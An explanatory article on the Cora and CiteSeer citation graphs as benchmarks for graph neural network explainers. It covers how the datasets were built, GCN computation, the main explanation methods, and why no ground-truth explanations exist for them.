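# Cora and CiteSeer as tests of explanations for node classifiers, and the problem of missing ground truth

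## What do Cora and CiteSeer contain, and what is being explained?

Cora and CiteSeer are two small graphs of computer science papers. Each node is a paper, and each edge is a citation between two papers. Each paper has a list of the words it contains and a single topic label. For almost two decades, researchers have used these graphs to test programs that predict a paper's topic from its words and citations.

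Many of those programs are graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute a representation of each node by combining its own features with those of its neighbours. A model that assigns each node to a class is called a node classifier. For a given paper, it outputs a probability for every topic but gives no reasons for them. Researchers have therefore built explainers, programs that take a trained model and pick out the nodes, edges or features that a prediction depended on. Cora and CiteSeer are standard datasets for testing explainers.

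### Where the data came from

Cora began as a search engine for computer science papers. Andrew McCallum led the project that built it at Just Research in the 1990s, and it came to cover more than 50,000 papers. *Automating the Construction of Internet Portals with Machine Learning* (McCallum, Nigam and colleagues, 2000) used the engine to illustrate how machine learning could do much of the labour of building a specialised portal. The project produced several datasets that are also called Cora. McCallum's *Data* offers one for matching citations that refer to the same paper, one for extracting titles and authors from paper headers, and one of research papers sorted into a topic hierarchy with 73 leaves. The benchmark graph derives from the topic hierarchy. A variant distributed by NetKit adds links between papers that share an author, so two articles that report results "on Cora" may have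 used different graphs.

CiteSeer was also a search engine. Lee Giles, Kurt Bollacker and Steve Lawrence created it in 1997 at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton to collect papers from the web and index their citations automatically. Pennsylvania State University later took over the hosting, and CiteSeerX replaced the original in 2008. CiteSeerX has now closed for lack of funding, and its links have redirected to the Internet Archive since March 2026. The closure does not affect the benchmark, which is a separate, fixed extract.

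Both datasets took roughly their present form in 2008, when researchers working on collective classification (labelling linked items jointly instead of one at a time) released small, cleaned versions. They reduced words to their stems and removed very common words, such as "the", and any word that occurred in fewer than ten documents. That left 1,433 distinct words for Cora and 3,703 for CiteSeer. A paper's features are a list of ones and zeros showing whether the paper contains each word, so they don't record word order or counts. According to the dataset's notes, as reproduced in a Haskell package on Hackage, the researchers also chose Cora's papers so that each one cites or is cited by at least one other paper in the set.

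*A Graph Convolutional Network Composition Framework for Semi-supervised Classification* (2020) lists the topics, which are broad. Cora has seven, all branches of machine learning: Neural Networks, Genetic Algorithms, Reinforcement Learning, Probabilistic Methods, Rule Learning, Case Based and Theory. CiteSeer has six, which cover a wider range of computer science: Agents, Artificial Intelligence, Databases, Information Retrieval, Machine Learning and Human Computer Interaction. Some of these overlap. A paper on machine learning is also a paper on artificial intelligence, but it gets only one label.

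The last change came in 2016, when Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*, drew 20 labelled papers at random from each class for training and another 1,000 papers for testing. Later researchers reused that draw, and it became the standard split. It gives a model 140 labels to learn from on Cora and 120 on CiteSeer. During training, the model has the words and citations of every paper, including the test papers, but not the test papers' labels.

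### Why the published counts differ

Anyone who compares two articles on these datasets will soon find different totals. The differences come from bookkeeping.

Yang and colleagues ignored the direction of citations. If paper $i$ cites paper $j$, they set both $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ji}$ to 1 in the table of links, so each link occupies two entries. Cora's 5,429 links become 10,858 entries, the figure in DeepHypergraph's *Source code for dhg.data.planetoid*. The more common figure today is 10,556, from *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.planetoid* in PyTorch Geometric, a software library that many GNN researchers use. That makes 5,278 undirected links, 151 fewer than the published number, probably because two papers that cite each other make two citations but only one undirected link.

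CiteSeer also has fewer links in PyTorch Geometric, with 9,104 directed edges, or 4,552 undirected ones, which is 180 fewer than the 4,732 published links. The library's loading code imports routines that merge duplicate edges and remove self-loops (edges from a node to itself), which probably account for part of the gap. The raw data is also incomplete. Czech Technical University's *CiteSeer* includes a warning that some papers appear in the citation table but have no content entry.

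CiteSeer's number of papers varies too, between 3,312 and 3,327. According to a comment in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.io.planetoid*, the numbering of the test papers has gaps, which belong to isolated nodes, and the loading code fills them with nodes whose word and label vectors are all zeros. The documentation of DGL, another graph library, describes the same repair. So the 15 extra entries are placeholders, with no words or links for an explainer to highlight. Both totals remain in use, and *An efficient scheme based on graph centrality to select nodes for training* (2021) gives 3,312 in its text and 3,327 in its table.

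| | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,708 | 3,312 or 3,327 |
| Distinct words | 1,433 | 3,703 |
| Topics | 7 | 6 |
| Published citation links | 5,429 | 4,732 |
| Directed edges in PyTorch Geometric | 10,556 | 9,104 |
| The same edges without direction | 5,278 | 4,552 |
| Training labels in the 2016 split | 140 | 120 |

A paper has about 3.9 neighbours on average in Cora and 2.7 in CiteSeer, based on PyTorch Geometric's counts. Both graphs are sparse, and a typical paper's neighbourhood is small enough to draw on a page.

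### How a graph convolutional network classifies one paper

The usual model in this line of work is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced and tested on both datasets. It works in layers. In each layer, every paper's representation becomes a weighted sum over the paper itself and its neighbours:

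$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_j^{(l)}$ is the row of numbers that represents paper $j$ after $l$ layers, and $h_j^{(0)}$ is its word vector. The set $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains paper $i$ and every paper linked to it, and $d_i$ is the size of that set. The fraction stops papers with many links from dominating the sum. The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ is learned in training and is the same for every paper. In the first layer, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

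For the whole graph at once, Kipf and Welling write the two-layer version as

$$Z = \text{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\;\text{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\, W^{(1)}\big)$$

where $X$ stacks all the word vectors and $\hat{A}$ holds the fractions $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ for linked papers, with zeros elsewhere. Softmax turns each paper's final scores into probabilities that add up to one. The topic with the highest probability is the prediction. On Cora, with the 16 hidden units that Kipf and Welling used, the first weight matrix takes 1,433 word entries down to 16 numbers and the second takes those 16 to seven topic scores, which makes 23,040 weights in all. Training changes these weights until the model gives high probability to the correct topics of the 140 labelled papers.

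As a toy example, suppose four papers form a chain, A–B–C–D, and the vocabulary has two words. A and D contain only "neuron", and B and C contain only "chromosome". The two possible topics are Neural Networks and Genetic Algorithms. Both weight matrices are the identity, so "neuron" counts towards the first topic and "chromosome" towards the second. If each paper is included as its own neighbour, the neighbour counts are $d_A = d_D = 2$ and $d_B = d_C = 3$.

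In the first layer, A takes half of its own vector and $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.408$ of B's:

$$h_A^{(1)} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 0) + 0.408\,(0, 1) = (0.500,\ 0.408)$$

B combines A, itself and C:

$$h_B^{(1)} = 0.408\,(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0, 1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0, 1) = (0.408,\ 0.667)$$

The second layer repeats the operation on these new vectors:

$$h_A^{(2)} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.500,\ 0.408) + 0.408\,(0.408,\ 0.667) = (0.417,\ 0.476)$$

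Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities of about 0.485 and 0.515. The model assigns A to Genetic Algorithms, although the only word in A is "neuron".

Paper C has no link to A, but its word affected the result because B received it in the first layer and passed it on to A in the second. If C's word vector were blank, A's scores would be (0.417, 0.340) and the prediction would switch to Neural Networks. Changing D's word from "neuron" to "chromosome", or removing it, doesn't change A's scores, because the word reaches C in the first layer and B in the second, and then the computation stops.

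In any GNN of this type with $L$ layers, information can travel at most $L$ steps, so a two-layer model's prediction for a paper can use only the words of papers within two steps. These nodes and the edges among them are the paper's neighbourhood, which many articles call the computational graph. An explainer needs to search only this neighbourhood.

Papers outside the neighbourhood can still affect the score slightly, which accounts of explainers usually don't mention. The fraction $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ depends on how many links a paper has, including links that lead out of the neighbourhood. In the chain, cutting the link between C and D lowers $d_C$ from 3 to 2. C's word then weighs more in B's sum, and A's score for Genetic Algorithms rises from 0.476 to 0.507. D affects A's score only through its link to C, since its content still has no influence. Software that cuts out a neighbourhood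 and recounts the links inside it can therefore get slightly different scores from those of the full graph.

Using the neighbours' words helps, even though they can outweigh a paper's own, because linked nodes tend to share a class, a property called homophily. Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so a neighbour's words are usually further evidence of a paper's topic. The gain is large when labels are scarce. With the 2016 split, Kipf and Welling's GCN labelled 81.5% of test papers correctly on Cora and 70.3% on CiteSeer. An ordinary neural network that used the words but not the citations labelled 55.1% and 46.5% correctly. A good explanation of a GCN's prediction on these graphs will therefore often have to mention other papers.

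### What an explainer returns

An explainer explains the model's output. Why a GCN assigned a paper to Neural Networks is a different question from why the paper is about neural networks, and the two can have different answers even when the predicted label is right. Going by the accuracies above, a GCN mislabels nearly one in five test papers on Cora and three in ten on CiteSeer, and an explainer has to account for those predictions as well.

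Explainers differ in which parts of the input they report. Some return nodes (selected papers from the neighbourhood), while others return edges (particular citations) or features (particular words). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, define an explanation as a subgraph that contains the target paper and has no cycles. They point out that a cycle can make an explanation circular, with one researcher's field explained by a colleague's and the colleague's by the first researcher's.

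Whatever the parts are, the explainer marks them with a mask. A soft mask gives each part a graded importance score, while a hard mask either selects a part or leaves it out. In *ZORRO*, Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) prefer hard masks, arguing that people struggle to make sense of a long list of intermediate scores. They describe an explanation as a set of nodes and a set of words, and it includes an entry of the word table only if the entry's paper and word are both in those sets. Three papers and ten words would therefore cover 30 entries. This format is compact, but it cannot show that one word matters in the target paper and a different word matters in a paper it cites.

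To compare explainers that return different kinds of output, researchers have to convert the outputs, which involves choices. To get node scores from edge scores, Funke and colleagues split each edge's score equally between its two ends and add up the shares. An edge with a score of 0.5 therefore contributes 0.25 to each paper, and a paper with many middling edges can score higher than a paper with a single important one. To get a hard mask from a soft one, a researcher has to pick a cut-off that the explainer did not supply, such as the five highest-scoring nodes, and a different cut-off gives a different explanation.

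### How the main explainers work

Gradient methods, the simplest kind, compute how fast the predicted topic's score would change with a small change in each input, and treat a large rate as a sign of importance. In the chain above, the rate for "chromosome" is 0.417 at paper A, 0.340 at B, 0.136 at C and zero at D. The rate is highest at A even though A does not contain the word. A common variant multiplies each rate by the input's actual value, which reduces A's figure to zero and leaves B with 0.340 and C with 0.136. Those two numbers add up to A's whole score for Genetic Algorithms, but only because the toy model is so simple.

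GNNExplainer learns two soft masks, one over the edges and one over the features. It optimises them so that the masked input carries as much information as possible about the model's original prediction (measured by mutual information). Liu and colleagues group it with methods that look for a simpler substitute for the full computation, and note that it does not check whether removing the selected parts would change the prediction.

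PGExplainer also produces a soft mask over edges, but it trains a separate small neural network to do so. This network scores each edge using the GNN's internal node representations, so the method needs access to the inside of the GNN. Once trained, the network can explain the classifications of many papers, but it cannot single out words.

PGM-Explainer uses only the GNN's inputs and outputs. It perturbs the features of papers in the target's neighbourhood, records how the GNN's predictions change, and fits a Bayesian network to the records. This network is a graph of which variables depend statistically on which others. The explanation is the set of papers that the target's prediction depends on in this network, so it is a hard mask over nodes and again includes no words.

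Shapley-based methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Each player receives the average of what they add when they join, taken over all the orders in which the players could arrive. For a GNN, the players are parts of the input and the payout is the prediction. In the chain, the two players can be B's word and C's word, with a payout of 1 if the model assigns A to Genetic Algorithms and 0 otherwise. Neither word is enough alone, since B's brings the Genetic Algorithms score only to 0.340 and C's only to 0.136, both below the 0.417 for Neural Networks. Together they are enough, so each receives one half. The gradient variant gave B two and a half times as much as C for the same prediction by the same model because it divides the score rather than the decision, which is what the Shapley rule divides in this setup.

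The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of players, so practical methods have to sample. SubgraphX, the best-known of them for GNNs, uses a tree search with random sampling to look for a connected group of nodes with a high Shapley value. It is still so slow that Funke and colleagues could run it only on a small synthetic graph and left it out of their tests on Cora and CiteSeer. Other explainers adapt the same few ideas. GraphSVX also uses Shapley values, GraphLIME fits a simple model around a single prediction, and Funke and colleagues' own Zorro builds a hard mask over nodes and words one element at a time.

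## Why are explanation methods tested on these two graphs?

*GNNExplainer* (2019), which introduced the explainer of that name, used neither Cora nor CiteSeer. Its real data were 4,337 molecules and 2,000 Reddit threads, each a separate graph, and the model classified whole graphs. For node classification, it used four artificial graphs with small planted patterns, such as a "house" of five nodes. These patterns determined each node's class, so the experimenters could check explanations against them.

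Citation graphs followed within about two years. By 2021, Funke and colleagues were describing Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed as the most commonly used datasets. PubMed is a larger citation graph, with 19,717 papers and three topics.

One good reason to test on real graphs is that results on artificial ones do not carry over. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve explainers on both kinds of data. Personalised PageRank, which scores edges by their position around the target node without using the model, found the planted patterns more accurately than any other method but did poorly on ten real graphs. Saliency, a plain gradient method, was among the least accurate on the artificial graphs but came first overall on the real ones. Funke and colleagues found the opposite pattern for gradient methods, which picked out the planted houses well but did only about as well as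 an empty explanation on Cora and CiteSeer.

Since then, papers have commonly used both artificial and real graphs. *GISExplainer* (2024) used the four artificial graphs from 2019 along with Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. *SES* (2024) combined artificial graphs with Cora, CiteSeer, a network of political blogs and a network of co-authors. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (2024) used only Cora and CiteSeer.

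Researchers still test explanation methods on Cora and CiteSeer. *GnnXemplar* (2025), *GRAFT* (2026) and *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) all test explanations on both graphs, and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses Cora but not CiteSeer. Four papers are too few to estimate what share of the field uses these graphs.

Much explanation research uses neither graph. Papers about classifying whole graphs, such as *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) and *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), need many labelled graphs, and Cora is a single graph. Some researchers also avoid citation graphs deliberately. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023)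 compared ten explainers on eight kinds of GNN and used only artificial graphs for node classification, so that they could check each explanation against the nodes it ought to contain. If Amara and colleagues are right, though, the resulting scores may not be a good guide to performance on real data.

### What makes the two graphs convenient

Testing an explainer requires a trained model, and a badly trained one spoils the test. On Cora and CiteSeer, bad training is easy to spot because researchers know roughly how accurate a GCN should be. Funke and colleagues' GCN labelled 79.4% of test papers correctly on Cora and 67.5% on CiteSeer, and Amara and colleagues' reached 80.3% and 67.6%. These results are a little below Kipf and Welling's original figures, but an accuracy of only 60% on Cora would suggest a bug.

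These numbers are comparable because the researchers share the 2016 split, which is still in use. *GNN-CB* (2026), a collection of GNN competitions for people and language models, uses it for its Cora task, with a further 500 papers for validation. But some papers depart from this convention. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* trains on 1,647 of Cora's papers, almost twelve times the usual 140. A model trained on that many labels may well rely on different words and neighbours, so two sets of explainer results on Cora can concern rather different models.

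The citation graphs also give an explainer both words and links to choose from. Only one of the four artificial graphs from 2019 has informative node features, so the other three cannot be used to test whether a method finds the right features. On Cora, Funke and colleagues collected the words that Zorro selected most often and retrained a GCN on those words alone. The GCN reached 72% accuracy with ten words, compared with 79% with all 1,433.

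The most practical reason is the size of the neighbourhoods. Funke and colleagues sampled 300 nodes at random from each of four graphs and counted how many nodes a two-layer GNN could use for each one. The fourth graph, Amazon Computers, links products that people often buy together.

| Nodes in the neighbourhood | Smallest | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 1 | 7 | 14.3 | 137 |
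| Cora | 2 | 19 | 40.8 | 213 |
| PubMed | 3 | 32 | 56.3 | 527 |
| Amazon Computers | 1 | 708 | 1,716.9 | 6,428 |

Seven nodes have $2^7 = 128$ subsets that could serve as an explanation, and 19 nodes have 524,288. A computer can try all of them in either case, but not for 708 nodes, where the number of subsets has 214 digits. A researcher could therefore compute exact Shapley values for the nodes, without sampling subsets, on at least half of the sampled CiteSeer papers.

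Some explanation methods are slow enough to need this help. Funke and colleagues timed each method on a small artificial graph with a three-layer GNN. A gradient method took 0.01 seconds per node, GNNExplainer 0.30, Zorro between 7 and 15 depending on its settings, and PGM-Explainer 32. SubgraphX took 4,895 seconds, or about 82 minutes. At that rate, explaining 300 nodes would take 17 days. Amara and colleagues found a similar spread on real graphs, where Occlusion, which removes one edge at a time and reruns the model, was about 10,000 times slower than Saliency.

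Explaining predictions on Cora and CiteSeer takes little compute mainly because the graphs are sparse, and only partly because they contain few papers. An explainer has to search only the neighbourhood of the node it is explaining, and Funke and colleagues note that a larger graph with the same average number of links per node would not slow Zorro down. PubMed has seven times as many papers as Cora, but its median neighbourhood is less than twice as large.

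### What they test badly

Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, which makes explanations hard to tell apart. *GATTA* (2026) reports homophily, the share of links that join two nodes of the same class, as 78.4% for a version of Cora called CoraML, 92.8% for CiteSeer and 80.2% for PubMed. The first two figures don't come from the standard files. CoraML is close to Cora, with 2,810 papers and seven topics. The CiteSeer version has only 1,681 papers and 602 words, about half the papers and a sixth of the words in the benchmark, so its figure may be well off for the usual graph. Still, the share would be only about 14% if links were unrelated to topic and seven topics were equally common.

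Suppose a paper on genetic algorithms has four neighbours. At CoraML's rate, about three of them are also on genetic algorithms and probably share much of its vocabulary. If two explainers each pick a different one of these three, both answers look sensible, but so would a random pick more than three times out of four. Deleting any one of the three leaves two others that support the same prediction. A reader therefore has little basis for choosing between the explainers, and a test that deletes the chosen neighbour may not distinguish them either.

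Funke and colleagues found direct evidence of this redundancy. After finding one explanation, they set aside its papers or its words and searched what was left for another. Each explanation had to preserve the prediction at least 85% of the time when random values from the data replaced everything else. About half of the 300 nodes they studied had two to ten such explanations that shared no entries in the word table. Two explainers can therefore return different explanations for the same prediction, and both will have found a sufficient reason for it.

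*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* used gradients to find the edges that mattered most to each of eight graph-learning methods, then compared removing those edges with removing random ones. Only a few of the methods consistently did better than random. Homophily can't be the whole reason, since several of the eight graphs tested were not citation graphs, but an advantage over random removal is hard to show when many neighbours are interchangeable.

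Explanations that list same-topic neighbours can also be misleading. A GCN's input includes the neighbours' words but not their topics. On PubMed, Funke and colleagues found papers that the model mislabelled even though nearly all the neighbours in the explanation shared the paper's true topic. For those papers, an explainer that only listed same-topic neighbours would look convincing but would not help anyone find the cause of the error.

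Explanations made only of edges cannot show when a paper's own words are enough to predict its topic. On Cora, Kipf and Welling report accuracies of 55.1% for the words-only network and 81.5% for the GCN, so the GCN correctly classified at least 26 papers in every hundred that the words-only network got wrong. On CiteSeer the minimum is just under 24. The links probably made the difference for those papers, so there are influential citations for an edge explainer to find. Where a paper's own words are enough, deleting every citation might leave the prediction unchanged, but an edge explainer will still rank some citation first.

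The 55.1% doesn't show how often this happens, because it comes from the words-only network, a different model with different weights, and the GCN learned its weights from neighbours' words as well. The direct check would be to run the trained GCN on each paper with all its links removed and count the predictions that stay the same. This would take almost no compute, and it would show how many of the predictions used to test an edge explainer depended on edges at all.

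Words are also redundant. *GRAFT* selects a single list of influential features for a whole model. When a GCN on Cora could see only the 20 words that GRAFT chose, it scored 0.793 on a measure of how much performance the model keeps. It scored 0.773 with 20 words chosen by frequency alone and 0.153 with 20 random words. These scores come from one training run, and another run might close the 0.02 gap between GRAFT and word frequency. Beating random words on Cora is therefore an easy test for an explanation method, since choosing words by frequency also passes it.

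CiteSeer also contains papers with no neighbours, so no edges can explain their predictions. The smallest neighbourhood in Funke and colleagues' CiteSeer sample was a single node, while Cora's smallest was two, since every paper there has at least one link. That single node may have been one of CiteSeer's 15 blank placeholders rather than a real paper, because a random sample of 300 would include one or two of them on average. By the GCN formula given earlier, a blank entry with no links scores zero on every topic, so the model gives all six topics equal probability and there is nothing to explain. Researchers should drop these entries before they sample.

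The models also make mistakes. Funke and colleagues' GCN misclassified about one test paper in five on Cora and one in three on CiteSeer. Their graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that combines neighbours differently, misclassified more than half of CiteSeer's test papers. Wrong predictions have causes too, but those causes are less likely to make sense to a reader who knows the subject.

Mixing correct and incorrect predictions also affects comparisons between explainers. Amara and colleagues scored the two groups separately on five real graphs and found that explainers generally did worse on the incorrect predictions. Only Saliency could still explain them. They concluded that studies that pool the two groups are biased towards gradient methods. Longa and colleagues avoid the issue by explaining only correct predictions. On CiteSeer, that would exclude about a third of the test papers,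 which are the ones someone debugging a model would most want to understand.

### Other graphs, and the case for keeping these

Researchers have mostly kept Cora and CiteSeer and tested on other graphs as well. *GnnXemplar* includes ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 computer science papers and 1,166,243 citations. It also uses a version of Cora with the papers' titles and abstracts, which makes up for the word list missing from the standard files. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) tests on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and three sets of web pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes.

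Amara and colleagues used the widest range of graphs and reported how well a GCN performed on each. The table lists eight of their eleven graphs.

| Graph | A node is | Nodes | Links | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | a paper | 2,708 | 5,429 | 80.3% |
| CiteSeer | a paper | 3,327 | 4,732 | 67.6% |
| PubMed | a paper | 19,717 | 44,338 | 77.9% |
| Facebook | an official page | 22,470 | 171,002 | 92.6% |
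| Chameleon | a Wikipedia page | 2,277 | 36,101 | 63.2% |
| Squirrel | a Wikipedia page | 5,201 | 217,073 | 37.6% |
| Actor | an actor | 7,600 | 33,544 | 28.6% |
| eBay | a transaction, or a detail such as an address | 288,853 | 1,225,808 | 95.3% |

The accuracies are not strictly comparable, because the GCN had only 20 labels per class on the three citation graphs and far more on the others. They still show why Cora and CiteSeer are hard to replace. Chameleon and Squirrel have low homophily, so they avoid the problem of interchangeable same-topic neighbours, and links seem to matter more there. *GRAFT* reports scores of 0.20 to 0.35 when a GNN keeps only 20 features on these graphs, against 0.64 to 0.90 on citation and co-author networks, though it warns that blanking out features is harder to interpret on the Wikipedia data. But the GCN correctly classifies only 37.6% of Squirrel's pages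 and 28.6% of the actors, with five classes in each case, so most of the predictions an explainer would have to explain on those two graphs are wrong.

Facebook looks better on these numbers because it is larger than PubMed, its nodes have features taken from the pages' descriptions, and the model usually classifies its nodes correctly. But its links are several times denser than Cora's, so slow explainers would have more to search.

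The eBay graph is the closest to a real use, since the task is to spot fraudulent transactions. The model's 95.3% accuracy is misleadingly high, because only about 1.5% of transactions are fraudulent and labelling them all legitimate would be more accurate. Amara and colleagues therefore explained only the frauds that the model caught. GNNExplainer was by far the best method on this graph, whereas Saliency had the best average over the ten public graphs, so the public results would have led to the wrong choice of explainer for eBay.

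Cora and CiteSeer are still useful, although that result is the best argument for using other graphs. Many of the published scores are on these two, so researchers can compare a new explainer with earlier ones. Both graphs are free to download, while eBay releases its data only on application. The neighbourhoods in Cora and CiteSeer are also small enough for a researcher to try every subset of nodes and see what a fast method missed, which nobody can do on Amazon Computers.

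This makes Cora and CiteSeer good for a first test. An explainer that can't find the papers that matter among seven probably won't find the products that matter among 708. Success on the small graphs is much weaker evidence than failure of how an explainer will do on large ones. For example, when a GCN was given only the nodes that PGM-Explainer had selected, its prediction stayed the same for 89% of the sampled nodes on Cora but only 19% on Amazon Computers.

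## Why is there no known correct explanation to compare with?

Every paper in Cora and CiteSeer has a topic label that can be used to check a GCN's prediction, but neither dataset contains anything for checking an explanation of that prediction. Such an explanation concerns why a particular trained model gave a paper a topic, which is a separate question from why the paper has its topic or why a person would give it that topic.

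A paper is about neural networks because of the research it reports. A person might file it under Neural Networks because of its title, abstract or conference. A GCN receives only the word lists of the paper and its neighbours, so its prediction may depend on evidence that has little in common with what the person used.

In the four-paper chain above, paper A contains only the word "neuron", so a person would label it Neural Networks. The model predicted Genetic Algorithms because "chromosome" in papers B and C outweighed "neuron". An explainer that highlighted "neuron" would match the person's reason but wrongly explain the model's prediction.

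An explainer has to show why the model predicted a particular topic for a paper, but the labels in Cora and CiteSeer give only the paper's topic. Adding a person's reasons for that topic wouldn't necessarily provide the correct explanation. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that even when researchers collect such reasons, it is not always clear that the model used them. When the model predicts the wrong topic, the person's reasons support a different topic from the one the explainer has to account for.

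Funke and colleagues call this the ground-truth dilemma, and compare collecting a true explanation to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about". Anyone can read all of a GCN's weights and repeat the calculation behind a prediction exactly, but that calculation involves every word of every paper in the neighbourhood, and a useful explanation has to leave most of them out. Which words to leave out depends on how importance is defined, and reasonable definitions give different answers. In the chain, multiplying gradients by inputs gave B's word two and a half times as much credit as C's, while the Shapley rule gave them equal credit, and both calculations were correct.

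### One prediction with several correct explanations

Even with an agreed definition of an explanation, a prediction may have several correct ones. Suppose a model assigns a paper to Genetic Algorithms whenever at least two of its neighbours contain the word "chromosome", and four of them do. If an explanation is the smallest set of neighbours that is enough for the prediction, any two of the four qualify, so there are six correct explanations. One explainer could return neighbours 1 and 2, another could return 3 and 4, and both would be right.

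Suppose a researcher records neighbours 1 and 2 as the correct answer and scores each explainer by the share of its neighbours that match. An explainer that returns one of the six pairs at random will match both neighbours one time in six, one neighbour four times in six, and neither one time in six. It scores 50% on average, although every pair it returns is correct. Testing it on more papers wouldn't help, because the answer key leaves out five of the six correct pairs.

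Other definitions give other answers for the same model and the same paper:

| Definition of the explanation | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Smallest set of neighbours that is enough for the prediction | Any two of the four (six sets) |
| Smallest set whose removal changes the prediction | Any three of the four (four sets) |
| Every neighbour whose removal alone changes the prediction | None |
| Shares of credit under the Shapley rule | One quarter each |

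Whether an explanation is "enough for the prediction" also depends on what replaces the neighbours it leaves out. Funke and colleagues describe a model that adds one number from each of four nodes and outputs class 1 if the total is at least zero. If zeros replace the numbers outside the explanation, an explanation that selects nothing is enough for class 1. If one replacement is −1 instead, the total is negative and the same explanation is no longer enough.

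The researchers found two to ten explanations for about half of the nodes they studied, using a version of Zorro that continues after its first success. After finding an explanation, it searches again twice, once excluding that explanation's words and once excluding its papers. It repeats this for each new explanation until the remaining papers and words can no longer preserve the prediction. They found multiple explanations for all four kinds of GNN they tested, and they expect many more if explanations may overlap.

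The two restarts run independently, so an explanation from one can overlap with an explanation from the other, and a count of ten may include such overlaps. A count of two still means two separate explanations, so an answer key with a single entry would be wrong for that node.

### How artificial benchmarks supply an answer

Researchers who want a known correct explanation can build a graph themselves, usually following the 2019 GNNExplainer paper. One of that paper's graphs, BA-Shapes, attaches house-shaped groups of nodes to a random graph. Each house is a square with a triangle on top, so it has five nodes and six edges. The random graph is a Barabási–Albert graph, which grows one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. A node's class is its position, which can be the roof, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. For any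 node in a house, the correct explanation is that house.

Funke and colleagues used a related graph, BA-Community, because it also has node features. It joins two such graphs, called communities, and a node's class, one of eight, depends on both its position and its community. Each node has ten numerical features. Eight are noise, and the other two tend to be negative in one community and positive in the other.

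In the artificial graphs, the designer decided that houses determine classes, so the answer key gives the reason for each class in the data. The model uses the same reason only if it learned to recognise whole houses. Cora has no answer key, because nobody assigned its topics by applying a formula to word lists and citations. Explainers often rank differently on artificial and real graphs, so success on houses is a poor guide to success on Cora.

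### Where planted answers go wrong

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) studied how the reasons for a model's predictions can differ from the planted ones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review of explanation methods, summarises the pitfalls that Faber et al. identified.

A model that has to tell two patterns apart needs to detect only one of them, because it can give the other class by default. Suppose it detects houses and classifies everything else as a five-node ring. The answer key lists the ring as the explanation for that class, but the model didn't use the ring, so an accurate explainer will score badly. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus et al., 2022) reports a model that behaves this way. It is a GNN built from decision trees, whose rules a person can read in full, and it was trained on graphs that contain either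 a house or a five-node ring. Its rule for the rings amounted to "not houses". On another benchmark, which attaches rings to a binary tree, its rule relied on nodes with two links. Most nodes on a ring have exactly two links and most nodes in a binary tree have one or three, so the model didn't need to detect a ring.

A model may also recognise a pattern from only part of it. A house contains a triangle and a square, for example, and the model may use only the triangle. An explainer that correctly returns the triangle then scores lower for leaving out two nodes that the model did not use.

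Other benchmarks are too easy. The planted pattern usually surrounds the target node, so a method can find it by picking nearby nodes without using the model. That is probably why personalised PageRank did so well on planted patterns in the comparison by Amara and colleagues. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) also reports that explainers with simple built-in assumptions could do extremely well on the usual benchmarks. Its method trains a simple linear model to imitate the GNN and then explains the linear model. This often outperformed GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer on eight popular benchmarks. If explaining a linear imitation works this well, those benchmarks probably don't test much of what makes GNNs hard to explain.

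The model can be at fault, because it is badly trained or because its design forces it to mix in nodes from outside the pattern. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, add that a weak model may use a completely different rationale, even if the data allow only one correct explanation. It is then a mistake to compare explanations of such a model with the planted answer.

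This worry remains even when a model is highly accurate. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of GNN to classify whole graphs in four artificial datasets, and the best model of each kind classified every graph correctly. But on three of the datasets, counting links is enough to do the same. In one of these, each graph contains either a house, which has six links, or a five-node ring, which has five. Graphs with a house average 2.08 links per node, and graphs with a ring average exactly 2. A model can learn to classify the graphs from that difference without detecting a house.

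They wrote a second answer key, in which the explanation is the set of nodes with more than three links, and scored the same explanations against both keys. A score of 1 is perfect, and random explanations score about 0.5. The table shows the results on houses and rings for two of the models, a GIN and a graph echo state network, which repeats one step many times using fixed random weights. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, and class activation mapping splits the output into a contribution from each node.

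| Model and explainer | Planted answer | Link-count answer |
|---|---|---|
| Echo state network, integrated gradients | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| Echo state network, class activation mapping | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN, integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GIN, class activation mapping | 0.911 | 0.812 |

The second answer key suggests that the echo state network had learned to count links and that both explainers were right about it. Judged only against the planted answer, both would have seemed mediocre.

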